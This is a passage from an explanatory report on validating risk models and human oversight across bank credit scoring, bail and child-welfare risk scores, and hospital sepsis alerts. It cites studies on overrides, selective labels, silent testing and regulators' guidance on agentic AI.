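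| Medium risk | 10,000 | 300 | 390 |
| High risk | 10,000 | 800 | 1,040 |

The bands are in the right order, but actual defaults are 30% higher than predicted in every band. The bank can probably keep the score and recalibrate it by raising the probability assigned to each band. If the high-risk band had instead defaulted less often than the medium one, the bank would need to rebuild the model. In either case, the bank would learn nothing about the applicants it refused, a gap that also affects bail and child-welfare scores.

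Back-testing a credit score can take years. If the score predicts default within two years, the bank won't have complete results for loans made in January 2026 until January 2028. For a full year of loans, it has to wait until the end of 2028, and by then it will have been lending on the score for three years. Missed payments in the first few months and changes in the mix of applicants give earlier but weaker warnings.

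Conditions can also change in ways that a test on old loans cannot reveal. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig studied US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. Lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors during this period, so they had less reason to care about anything investors would not see. Borrowers who got loans became riskier than earlier borrowers who looked the same on the reported measures. A model fitted to the earlier loans then predicted too few defaults among the later ones, especially for borrowers whose unreported information mattered most.

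In this case, reading individual loan files could have given an earlier warning than back-testing. An underwriter in 2005 could have noticed weak evidence of income long before the borrower defaulted. But the underwriter's employer made money by selling the loans, and a reviewer in that position may have little incentive to object.

### Where people still step in

People decide whether a bank may use a model and for what purposes. The regulators warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, so approval for one kind of loan shouldn't automatically extend to another.

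People also adjust a model's results with overlays, which usually apply to a whole group of loans. If a model predicts that 2% of a portfolio will default but unemployment has begun to rise, managers might raise the forecast to 2.5%. SR 26-2 lists overlays among the possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected. It also recommends outcomes analysis for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, to check that judgement. A bank can check an overlay in the same way if it records the model's original prediction. If 2.1% of the loans default, the overlay made the forecast worse, because the model's 2% was closer than the managers' 2.5%.

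Staff review individual applications mainly as exceptions and appeals. An applicant may have too little credit history for the model to use, or may say that a debt on the file belongs to somebody else. In the second case, staff can correct the record and run the score again without second-guessing the model. Some laws give applicants a right to contest the decision, but this varies by jurisdiction.

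The most contentious kind of exception is an override, in which a loan officer approves an applicant who scored below the bank's cutoff (a low-side override) or refuses one who passed it (a high-side override).

A bank can test its low-side overrides. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants below the cutoff, whose average predicted risk is 12%. The score implies 24 defaults, give or take about 5. If only 14 borrowers default, the officers probably knew something that the score did not include. But a group can default less than predicted and still lose the bank money. If the bank loses money on groups with a default rate above 8%, it would lose money at 18 defaults (9%) but not at 14 (7%). The bank can't run this test on high-side overrides, where officers reject applicants above the cutoff, because it never made those loans.

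### Whether loan officers improve on the score

The evidence on actual overrides is mixed, and much of it is about small-business lending. *Information or Insurance?* (Brown, Schaller, Westerfeld and colleagues, 2012) covers nine Swiss banks that used the same rating model for small firms. When new figures changed a client's rating, loan officers reversed the change about one time in five, for improvements as well as deteriorations. Their adjustments predicted later loan performance only to a limited extent, which suggests that the officers were mostly protecting clients from changes in their loan terms. A bank might value that for its client relationships, but it did little to make the ratings more accurate.

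Loan officers may keep some discretion even when they can't override a model. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), studied a bank that decided loans by score alone but paid its officers according to how much they lent. The officers entered the applicants' data, and when an application failed, they often changed the inputs and tried again until it passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. The bank's records would have shown few overrides, and reviewers could have blamed the model for back-test errors that came from the inputs.

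*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared people with an algorithm more directly, in a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. This is evidence against replacing a good algorithm with a person, but it is weaker evidence about a person who sees the algorithm's answers and changes a few of them.

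In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with firms that sell to other businesses on credit. Some of the firms could adjust an AI model's recommendation, and this discretion improved their lending results. These lenders may have known things about their customers that the model did not, and they were risking their own money. The officers in Berg and colleagues' study had neither advantage when they retyped an application. A bank therefore can't assume that its overrides help or that they do harm. It has to record them and test them the same way it tests the score.

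### Why the guidance leaves out generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a single footnote, and the only reason the regulators give is that the models are new and changing rapidly. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece published that June, argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks. That is a fair reading, since the regulators still want each bank to choose controls for these systems through its own risk management and governance.

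The agencies also planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance to national banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The request was still only a plan in June, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. The agencies do not appear to have published it by the end of November 2026, so it is not known whether or how the request will cover human review. The FDIC issued its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' information technology.

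US regulators have been asking banks about human review anyway, according to unnamed sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The regulators reportedly want to know how banks approve AI agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank would shut an agent down.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) went further and issued a framework for examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. (The framework calls AI "super intelligence", as the US government now does.) Under it, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework itself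 went through in-the-loop review, since the OCC prepared it with the help of AI and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

Human review has a much larger role in the OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI than in SR 26-2. According to Ballard Spahr's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks’ Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's summary, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does, and clicking a button to approve may not count as meaningful oversight. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), adds that oversight may fail when reviewers have too many approvals or too little time to intervene. The advice most relevant to the bank's letters to applicants concerns invented fees, rates and policies. Legal 500's *Hallucinated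 Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests limiting what a system may tell customers automatically and requiring verification where the effects could be larger.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It applies only to banks the OCC supervises.

### Whether back-testing could carry over

The regulators' own reason for the exclusion suggests that nobody has worked out how to back-test generative systems well, rather than that back-testing doesn't work for them. The OCC's framework also supports this reading. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some principles of model risk management useful for these systems, provided that banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to models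 that change often and do not always give the same answer.

The Basel test has always been applied to a changing process, since a trading desk's positions and loss limit change every day. Frequent change is therefore a weaker objection to back-testing than it may seem. An unannounced update to a vendor's model is a harder problem, because the year's results then come from two different systems.

The exclusion also covers some systems that a bank could back-test. If a language model read loan applications and returned a probability of default, the bank could compare its predictions with actual defaults among later borrowers, as it would for any other credit score.

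A bank could apply the same test to letters by drawing 250 at random, tolerating a 1% error rate, and using the trading desk's zones. With letters, though, the count would depend on how many of the errors the reviewer finds. If 2% of the letters are wrong and the reviewer finds every bad one in the sample, the test comes out green 44% of the time, as in the table above. If the reviewer finds only 60% of them, the apparent error rate is 1.2%, and the chance of a green result rises to 82%.

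Better methods could reduce the cost. Greenberg Traurig lists the use of a language model as a judge among the framework's kinds of testing, and such a judge could read every letter. The bank would still need people to check the judge, because it might miss the same errors that the first model makes. So the exclusion mainly reflects immature methods, but banks will probably still have to pay people to produce reference answers for open-ended text.

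Agents that can move money are also harder to back-test, because their most serious failures may be rare. If an agent makes 250 test payments without a mistake, the bank can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1.2%. At 10,000 payments a month, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 120 wrong payments. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC wants monitoring to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Until the bank has a much longer record, it has good reason to cap the size of payments the agent can make alone and have a person approve larger ones.

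## Bail and child-welfare risk scores: what people add by overriding

Courts and child-welfare agencies use risk scores much as banks do, except that a person decides every case. A bail judge may see a score that estimates the chance of misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or being rearrested before trial. A call screener at a child-abuse hotline may see one that estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home later. Both can override the score. Researchers can test whether the overrides improve on it, but they first have to account for missing data in the records.

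### Selective labels

Nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome (a "label"), and those cases may not be typical of the rest. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they refuse. In bail, this problem can make a risk score look better than it is, as an invented example shows.

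Suppose a court assigns cases to its judges at random, so that each judge gets a similar mix of 1,250 defendants. Following the score would mean releasing the 1,000 rated lowest risk and detaining the other 250. The court wants to know how much misconduct this would lead to, but no judge has released all 1,000.

| | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
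| Judge A | 800 of 1,000 | 96 | 12% |
| Judge B | 900 of 1,000 | 117 | 13% |
| Projection if a judge released everyone | 1,000 of 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

A simple back-test would pool the people these two judges released and give a misconduct rate of 12.5% (213 of 1,700 cases). That is too low, because the judges detained people who were riskier than their scores suggested. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending a straight line through the two judges' rates gives 14% if everyone were released.

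The court can now assess Judge C, who also releases 1,000 of her 1,250 defendants. She releases some high scorers and detains some low scorers, and 160 of the people she releases commit misconduct. Following the score would have released the same number of people with 140 cases of misconduct, so her overrides led to 20 more cases. The comparison has to hold the number released constant, because otherwise a strict judge could look skilled just by releasing fewer people.

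### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city had developed its score locally and tested it on its own defendants. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges worked rotating shifts, which assigned cases to them almost at random. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

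About 90% of the judges did worse than the score would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points). By the break-even formula, most judges introduced more errors than they corrected.

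The other 10% did better than the score. This probably wasn't luck, since a judge's results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into a group that probably did worse than the score and a group with a better chance of beating it, to see how the better judges differed. The two groups overrode the score about equally often and treated the facts used to calculate it, such as criminal record, in much the same way. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

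The groups differed in how they used information the score left out. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a strong indicator of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, which did predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, while stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

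Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The stronger judges' rate barely changed.

These results depend on the projection to full release. If the researchers instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version, which projects only up to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumes the best or the worst beyond that, still puts the share at 87% or more. The finding also holds when the researchers count only missed court dates, count only new crimes, or weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

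The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper by Angelova and colleagues in 2025. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that 62 judges is a small sample and treats the explanation of what the better judges do as suggestive.

A court could not easily use this method to decide which judges should keep their discretion. The average judge in the study heard about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance could move that judge's result by about 3 points either way, which is more than the average effect of overriding.

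Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct rates changed little.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead tested whether judges decide better when they see a score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age, the current charge and criminal history. The judge then either released the person without a payment or required cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gave an early analysis. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*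 (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used interim data from 1,891 cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone.

Randomisation is another way to deal with selective labels. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees the score for only one group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people without bail, of whom 140 are rearrested and 560 are not. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 140 are rearrested and 580 are not. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have avoided rearrest if released without bail, but random assignment makes that number, N, about the same in both. The judge therefore required bail unnecessarily from N − 560 people without the score and N − 580 with it. Subtracting one from the other removes N and shows that, with the score, the judge required unnecessary bail from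 about 20 fewer people, with no increase in rearrests.

In the real trial, seeing the score made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had. The trial never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed, but they concluded that it would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

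This doesn't necessarily contradict the study of the 62 judges, because the two measure accuracy differently. In the group without the score, the Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%. Of all the cases, 5% led to a new violent offence. For that outcome, a court that never required bail would be wrong only about 5% of the time, so a harsher system will almost always look less accurate. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judge and score at the same release rate. The Wisconsin comparison shows that the tool's recommendations were too strict if unnecessary bail counts as much as a missed offender, but not that the judge was better at identifying risky defendants.

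The Wisconsin tool may have been poor at that too. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the trial's final results, in which judges who saw the score moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people whose judges saw the score were accused of new crimes, against 27% in the other group, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

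Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the tool may not have classified risk well in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, with only about 5% of people likely to respond to it. If so, even a highly accurate score could not have reduced misconduct much. A court that adopts a score from elsewhere should therefore test it on its own defendants and check whether the decisions it informs affect the outcome.

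### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool draws on public records about everyone involved, including past contact with child welfare and the courts, and gives each call a score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home is 18 or more, the screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

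The developers built the tool from the county's records of calls between 2010 and 2014. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the county's work on the tool also included an ethical analysis before launch and an independent evaluation of its impact afterwards. After launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from false information. Most scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off. Tests on old records could not reveal this fault because it arose only in live use.

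De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to test the screeners. They recalculated the score that each call should have received and compared it with the one on the screen. Calls that displayed a middling score, from 11 to 15, show the clearest difference:

| Displayed score of 11–15 | Calls investigated | Investigated families accepted for services |
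|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | Nearly 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | About 15% |

If the screeners had followed the score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. They were noticeably worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

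The screeners did take the tool into account. After the launch, they investigated more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but it is consistent with staff using the score without depending on it.

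De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, where the correct information remained. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

One weakness of the study is that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the screeners mostly by whether they agreed with the corrected score, and some corrected scores included information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation produced that information, the corrected score would agree with the decision to investigate partly because of the investigation. The researchers expect that these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

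### Overrides and racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of Allegheny decisions. If the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account.

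The same team then repeated its calculations with updated data from the county in an *Extended Analysis* (2022), and the main result held. County officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that staff could always override the tool, according to the Associated Press report *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022). The comparison was hypothetical, since the county never let the tool decide alone, but an agency needs such a comparison to learn what its reviewers contribute.

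A more serious objection is that a smaller gap doesn't prove the decisions were better. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the study as showing that workers overrode "erroneous" decisions, but the gap alone can't establish that. Some of the overrides may have left children at risk. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed than their results on race. Selective labels make the question harder to settle, because the agency learns much less about families it doesn't investigate.

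De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial disparities. This is compatible with the 20-point and 9-point figures because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone.

Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky. Judges there ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, as *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. The recommendations still influenced judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Disparities can therefore grow even when two defendants get the same lenient recommendation,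 if judges follow it for one and ignore it for the other.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers an algorithm's risk scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. An agency therefore can't assume that either the score or the reviewer will be fairer, and has to compare their results by group.

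### Information that the score lacks

The bail judges had little to go on besides the score. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the score left out, but most judges used them badly. The Allegheny screeners had a caller's account of what was happening to the child and records they could check themselves. This difference in information probably explains much of the gap between the two results, though the studies also measured different things.

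The source of the information matters as well as the amount. If the county had replaced the original records with a summary of the tool's inputs, the screeners would have seen the same false zeros that produced the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that displaying the inputs to explain the score might have helped staff discover the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the records at all.

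A court that wants to keep overrides could ask judges to record the fact that justifies each one, then check which kinds of fact predict misconduct. As with a bank's low-side overrides, this works best when a judge releases someone who would have been detained based on the score. When a judge detains someone who would have been released, the court would need to compare judges with one another. Either way, the court would collect the kind of evidence Green wants from any agency that relies on human oversight.

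Reviewers also do not reliably find technical faults. The Allegheny screeners made up for many wrong scores on individual calls but apparently did not realise that the tool was broken. The county could have found the false zeros more directly by running the tool silently before launch and comparing its live inputs with the records, and it could have repeated that check regularly after launch. Staff with their own information are most useful for faults that nobody thought to check for.

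That protection may weaken as staff change. Screeners hired after August 2016 have never had to decide without the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether these newer screeners would resist a wrong score as well as their predecessors did. The county could find out by hiding the score on a random sample of calls until the screener has recorded a first decision.

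## Sepsis alerts: silent testing before clinicians see a score

Sepsis occurs when a patient's reaction to an infection is so severe that it damages their own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. An alert helps only if someone then goes to the patient, looks for an infection and decides whether to treat it.

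### What a silent test measures

A hospital can first run the model silently, on live patients with the scores hidden from clinicians. Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, did this for 77 days in 2024 with the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays and counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

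| Measure | Meaning | Result at Tufts |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | Chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged beforehand | 62% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis whom it never flagged | 87.6% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 14.5% |
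| Alert volume | Patients flagged per day, calculated from the figures above | About 58 |

Three numbers are enough to work out how many false alarms staff will face:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence)

At Tufts, 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, or 330 in every 10,000. The model would flag about 205 of those and miss 125. It would also flag 12.4% of the other 9,670 stays, or about 1,200, giving nearly six false alarms for each true one. If sepsis were half as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about twelve false alarms for each true one.

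A silent test should also break the results down by group. At Tufts, the model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups, but not across ages. It flagged about a third of all patients over 69. Among patients under 34, it flagged very few and missed nearly two thirds of the sepsis cases, although that group had only 54 cases.

Each hospital also needs to check calibration locally, as with a credit score. Epic's score is not a probability, so the hospital has to find out how often its own patients with a given score, such as 25, develop sepsis.

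These figures count each patient once, but a nurse may see several alerts for the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score. Measured this way, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The patient-level figures may be good enough for a hospital that wants a watch list, but a hospital that wants a nurse to respond to every alert should plan around the hourly figures.

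### Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

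The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom clinicians had been slow to treat. This ratio is a better measure of what the alert could add than its sensitivity.

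Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported Epic's response. The company said the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, and cited a study at another health system that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two thirds of sepsis cases. Epic also defined sepsis differently, using billing codes that the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise about whether and when sepsis began.

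A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients found that the model looked accurate partly because it used tests and treatments that clinicians order once they suspect sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*, 2024). Such a model can easily pass a silent test. The hospital should therefore count only scores produced before the first order for antibiotics or a relevant test.

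### The second version

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site. The old one, by then running silently, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to give staff information they don't already have.

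False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overload its staff with alerts. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

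### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

Researchers at the University of California San Diego designed their own model, COMPOSER, to raise fewer false alarms. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) that the model labels a case "indeterminate" when the data differ too much from the cases it was trained on, perhaps because somebody entered a wrong value.

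Before launch, physicians reviewed the silent model's outputs in real time and judged whether the alerts were accurate and useful. The team then adjusted the model to make its alerts more timely and appropriate.

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. Its alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart and shows the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The two departments had about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts and closed only about 6% without answering.

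*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reported that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital during the alert's first five months. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without it, which implies about 22 lives saved. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments in 53% of cases, against an expected 48%.

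The effect on deaths is less certain than the 1.9-point improvement suggests. The actual death rate was 10.3% before launch and fell by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about one point. More than half of the improvement comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction may be right, since the alert went live at the start of winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison group from the same months. Several of the model's developers also helped evaluate it.

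The study's definition of sepsis is another problem. It counted a patient as septic only if staff had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If the alert led staff to treat milder infections, more low-risk patients would be counted, and the death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. The number of sepsis patients did rise, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, but their organ-damage scores at onset were the same as before, which is evidence against this explanation.

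Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even in large studies. *Digital innovation in healthcare* studied 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced their systems. After adjusting for existing trends, the researchers found a significant fall in only two of the three groups that had introduced a sepsis screening tool.

### Testing whether an alert helps patients

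Good results in silent testing don't show that an alert helps patients. Staff might ignore the alert or already have spotted the sepsis, earlier treatment might make no difference, and false alarms might lead to unnecessary antibiotics. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies had examined clinical outcomes in real use.

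The most reliable test is to show the alert for a random selection of patients, as the Wisconsin trial did with its bail score. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a hospital that did this with 598 emergency patients with sepsis and combined the alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. Boussina and colleagues identify the alert as Epic's, the score that had done badly in Michigan. So an inaccurate score may still help if the response to it is good, though this was a small trial at a single hospital and the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement.

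Randomising individual patients is a problem when the same nurse looks after both groups, because an alert for one patient may make the nurse more watchful with all of them. A hospital can instead introduce the alert ward by ward in random order. In Saudi Arabia's SCREEN trial, whose protocol is *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert ran hidden on 45 wards from the start, and every two months it became visible to staff on five more wards. The wards where it was still hidden provided a comparison group from the same months, which the San Diego study lacked.

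In the SCREEN trial of 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with visible alerts, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The alerts used a simple rule based on three vital signs, with no machine learning, but a nurse and a physician had to acknowledge each one. The trial is the best evidence so far that sepsis alerts can save lives, though it doesn't show that a more sophisticated score would save more.

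A hospital that won't randomise can use regression discontinuity, one of the designs that Poursoltan and colleagues suggest for systems in routine use. Patients who score 24 are about as ill as those who score 25, but only the second group triggers an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the alert is probably the cause. This method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold. Frequent rescoring also blurs the comparison, since a patient at 24 may reach 25 a quarter of an hour later.

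More trials are under way. One, of sepsis and deterioration scores, began in February 2026 and should finish collecting its main results in December 2027, according to Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations. Its primary outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a high score, so the results may be more informative about staff response than about survival.

### Monitoring after staff begin to respond

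After launch, a feedback loop distorts monitoring because prevented cases count as false alarms. In a preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its positive predictive value appeared about 65% lower than it really was, and its sensitivity about 40% lower. A hospital that trusted those figures might retrain or abandon a working model.

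Ansari and colleagues propose counting prevented cases as correct alerts. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 100 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others deteriorate. The model appears to have a positive predictive value of 10% and a sensitivity of 50%. If the hospital estimates that treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 100 cases, the corrected figures are 20% (200 of 1,000) and 67% (200 of 300).

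The estimate of 100 is hard to make because it requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for every reason why some patients received it and others didn't. The method also works only for models that make a single prediction per patient, so it can't yet evaluate a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

Bias can also work in the opposite direction, making a sepsis alert look more accurate than it is. Many studies count a case only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. A false alarm can then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, which used data from after the new model went live. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates, which is somewhat reassuring. They could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

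Withholding some alerts at random would give unbiased figures, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes harder to justify ethically once staff depend on the alerts. The best time to do it is therefore at launch.

Checks that don't need outcomes avoid most of this problem. San Diego tracks whether the typical values of the model's inputs stay within expected limits, in addition to checking its accuracy every two weeks. A hospital can also watch the number of alerts. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from Epic's model jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

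### What clinicians add, and what alert fatigue takes away

About 85% of the patients flagged at Tufts did not have sepsis, an error rate far above the break-even point for any plausible reviewer. If a hospital automatically gave antibiotics to everyone flagged, it would treat about six people without sepsis for each person with it. A clinician can ask about symptoms, examine the patient and order a test, and may find another cause for a racing heart. Reviewers of a credit score rarely have such good ways to get new information. But patients the model misses don't trigger an alert, so staff still have to look for sepsis in patients who weren't flagged.

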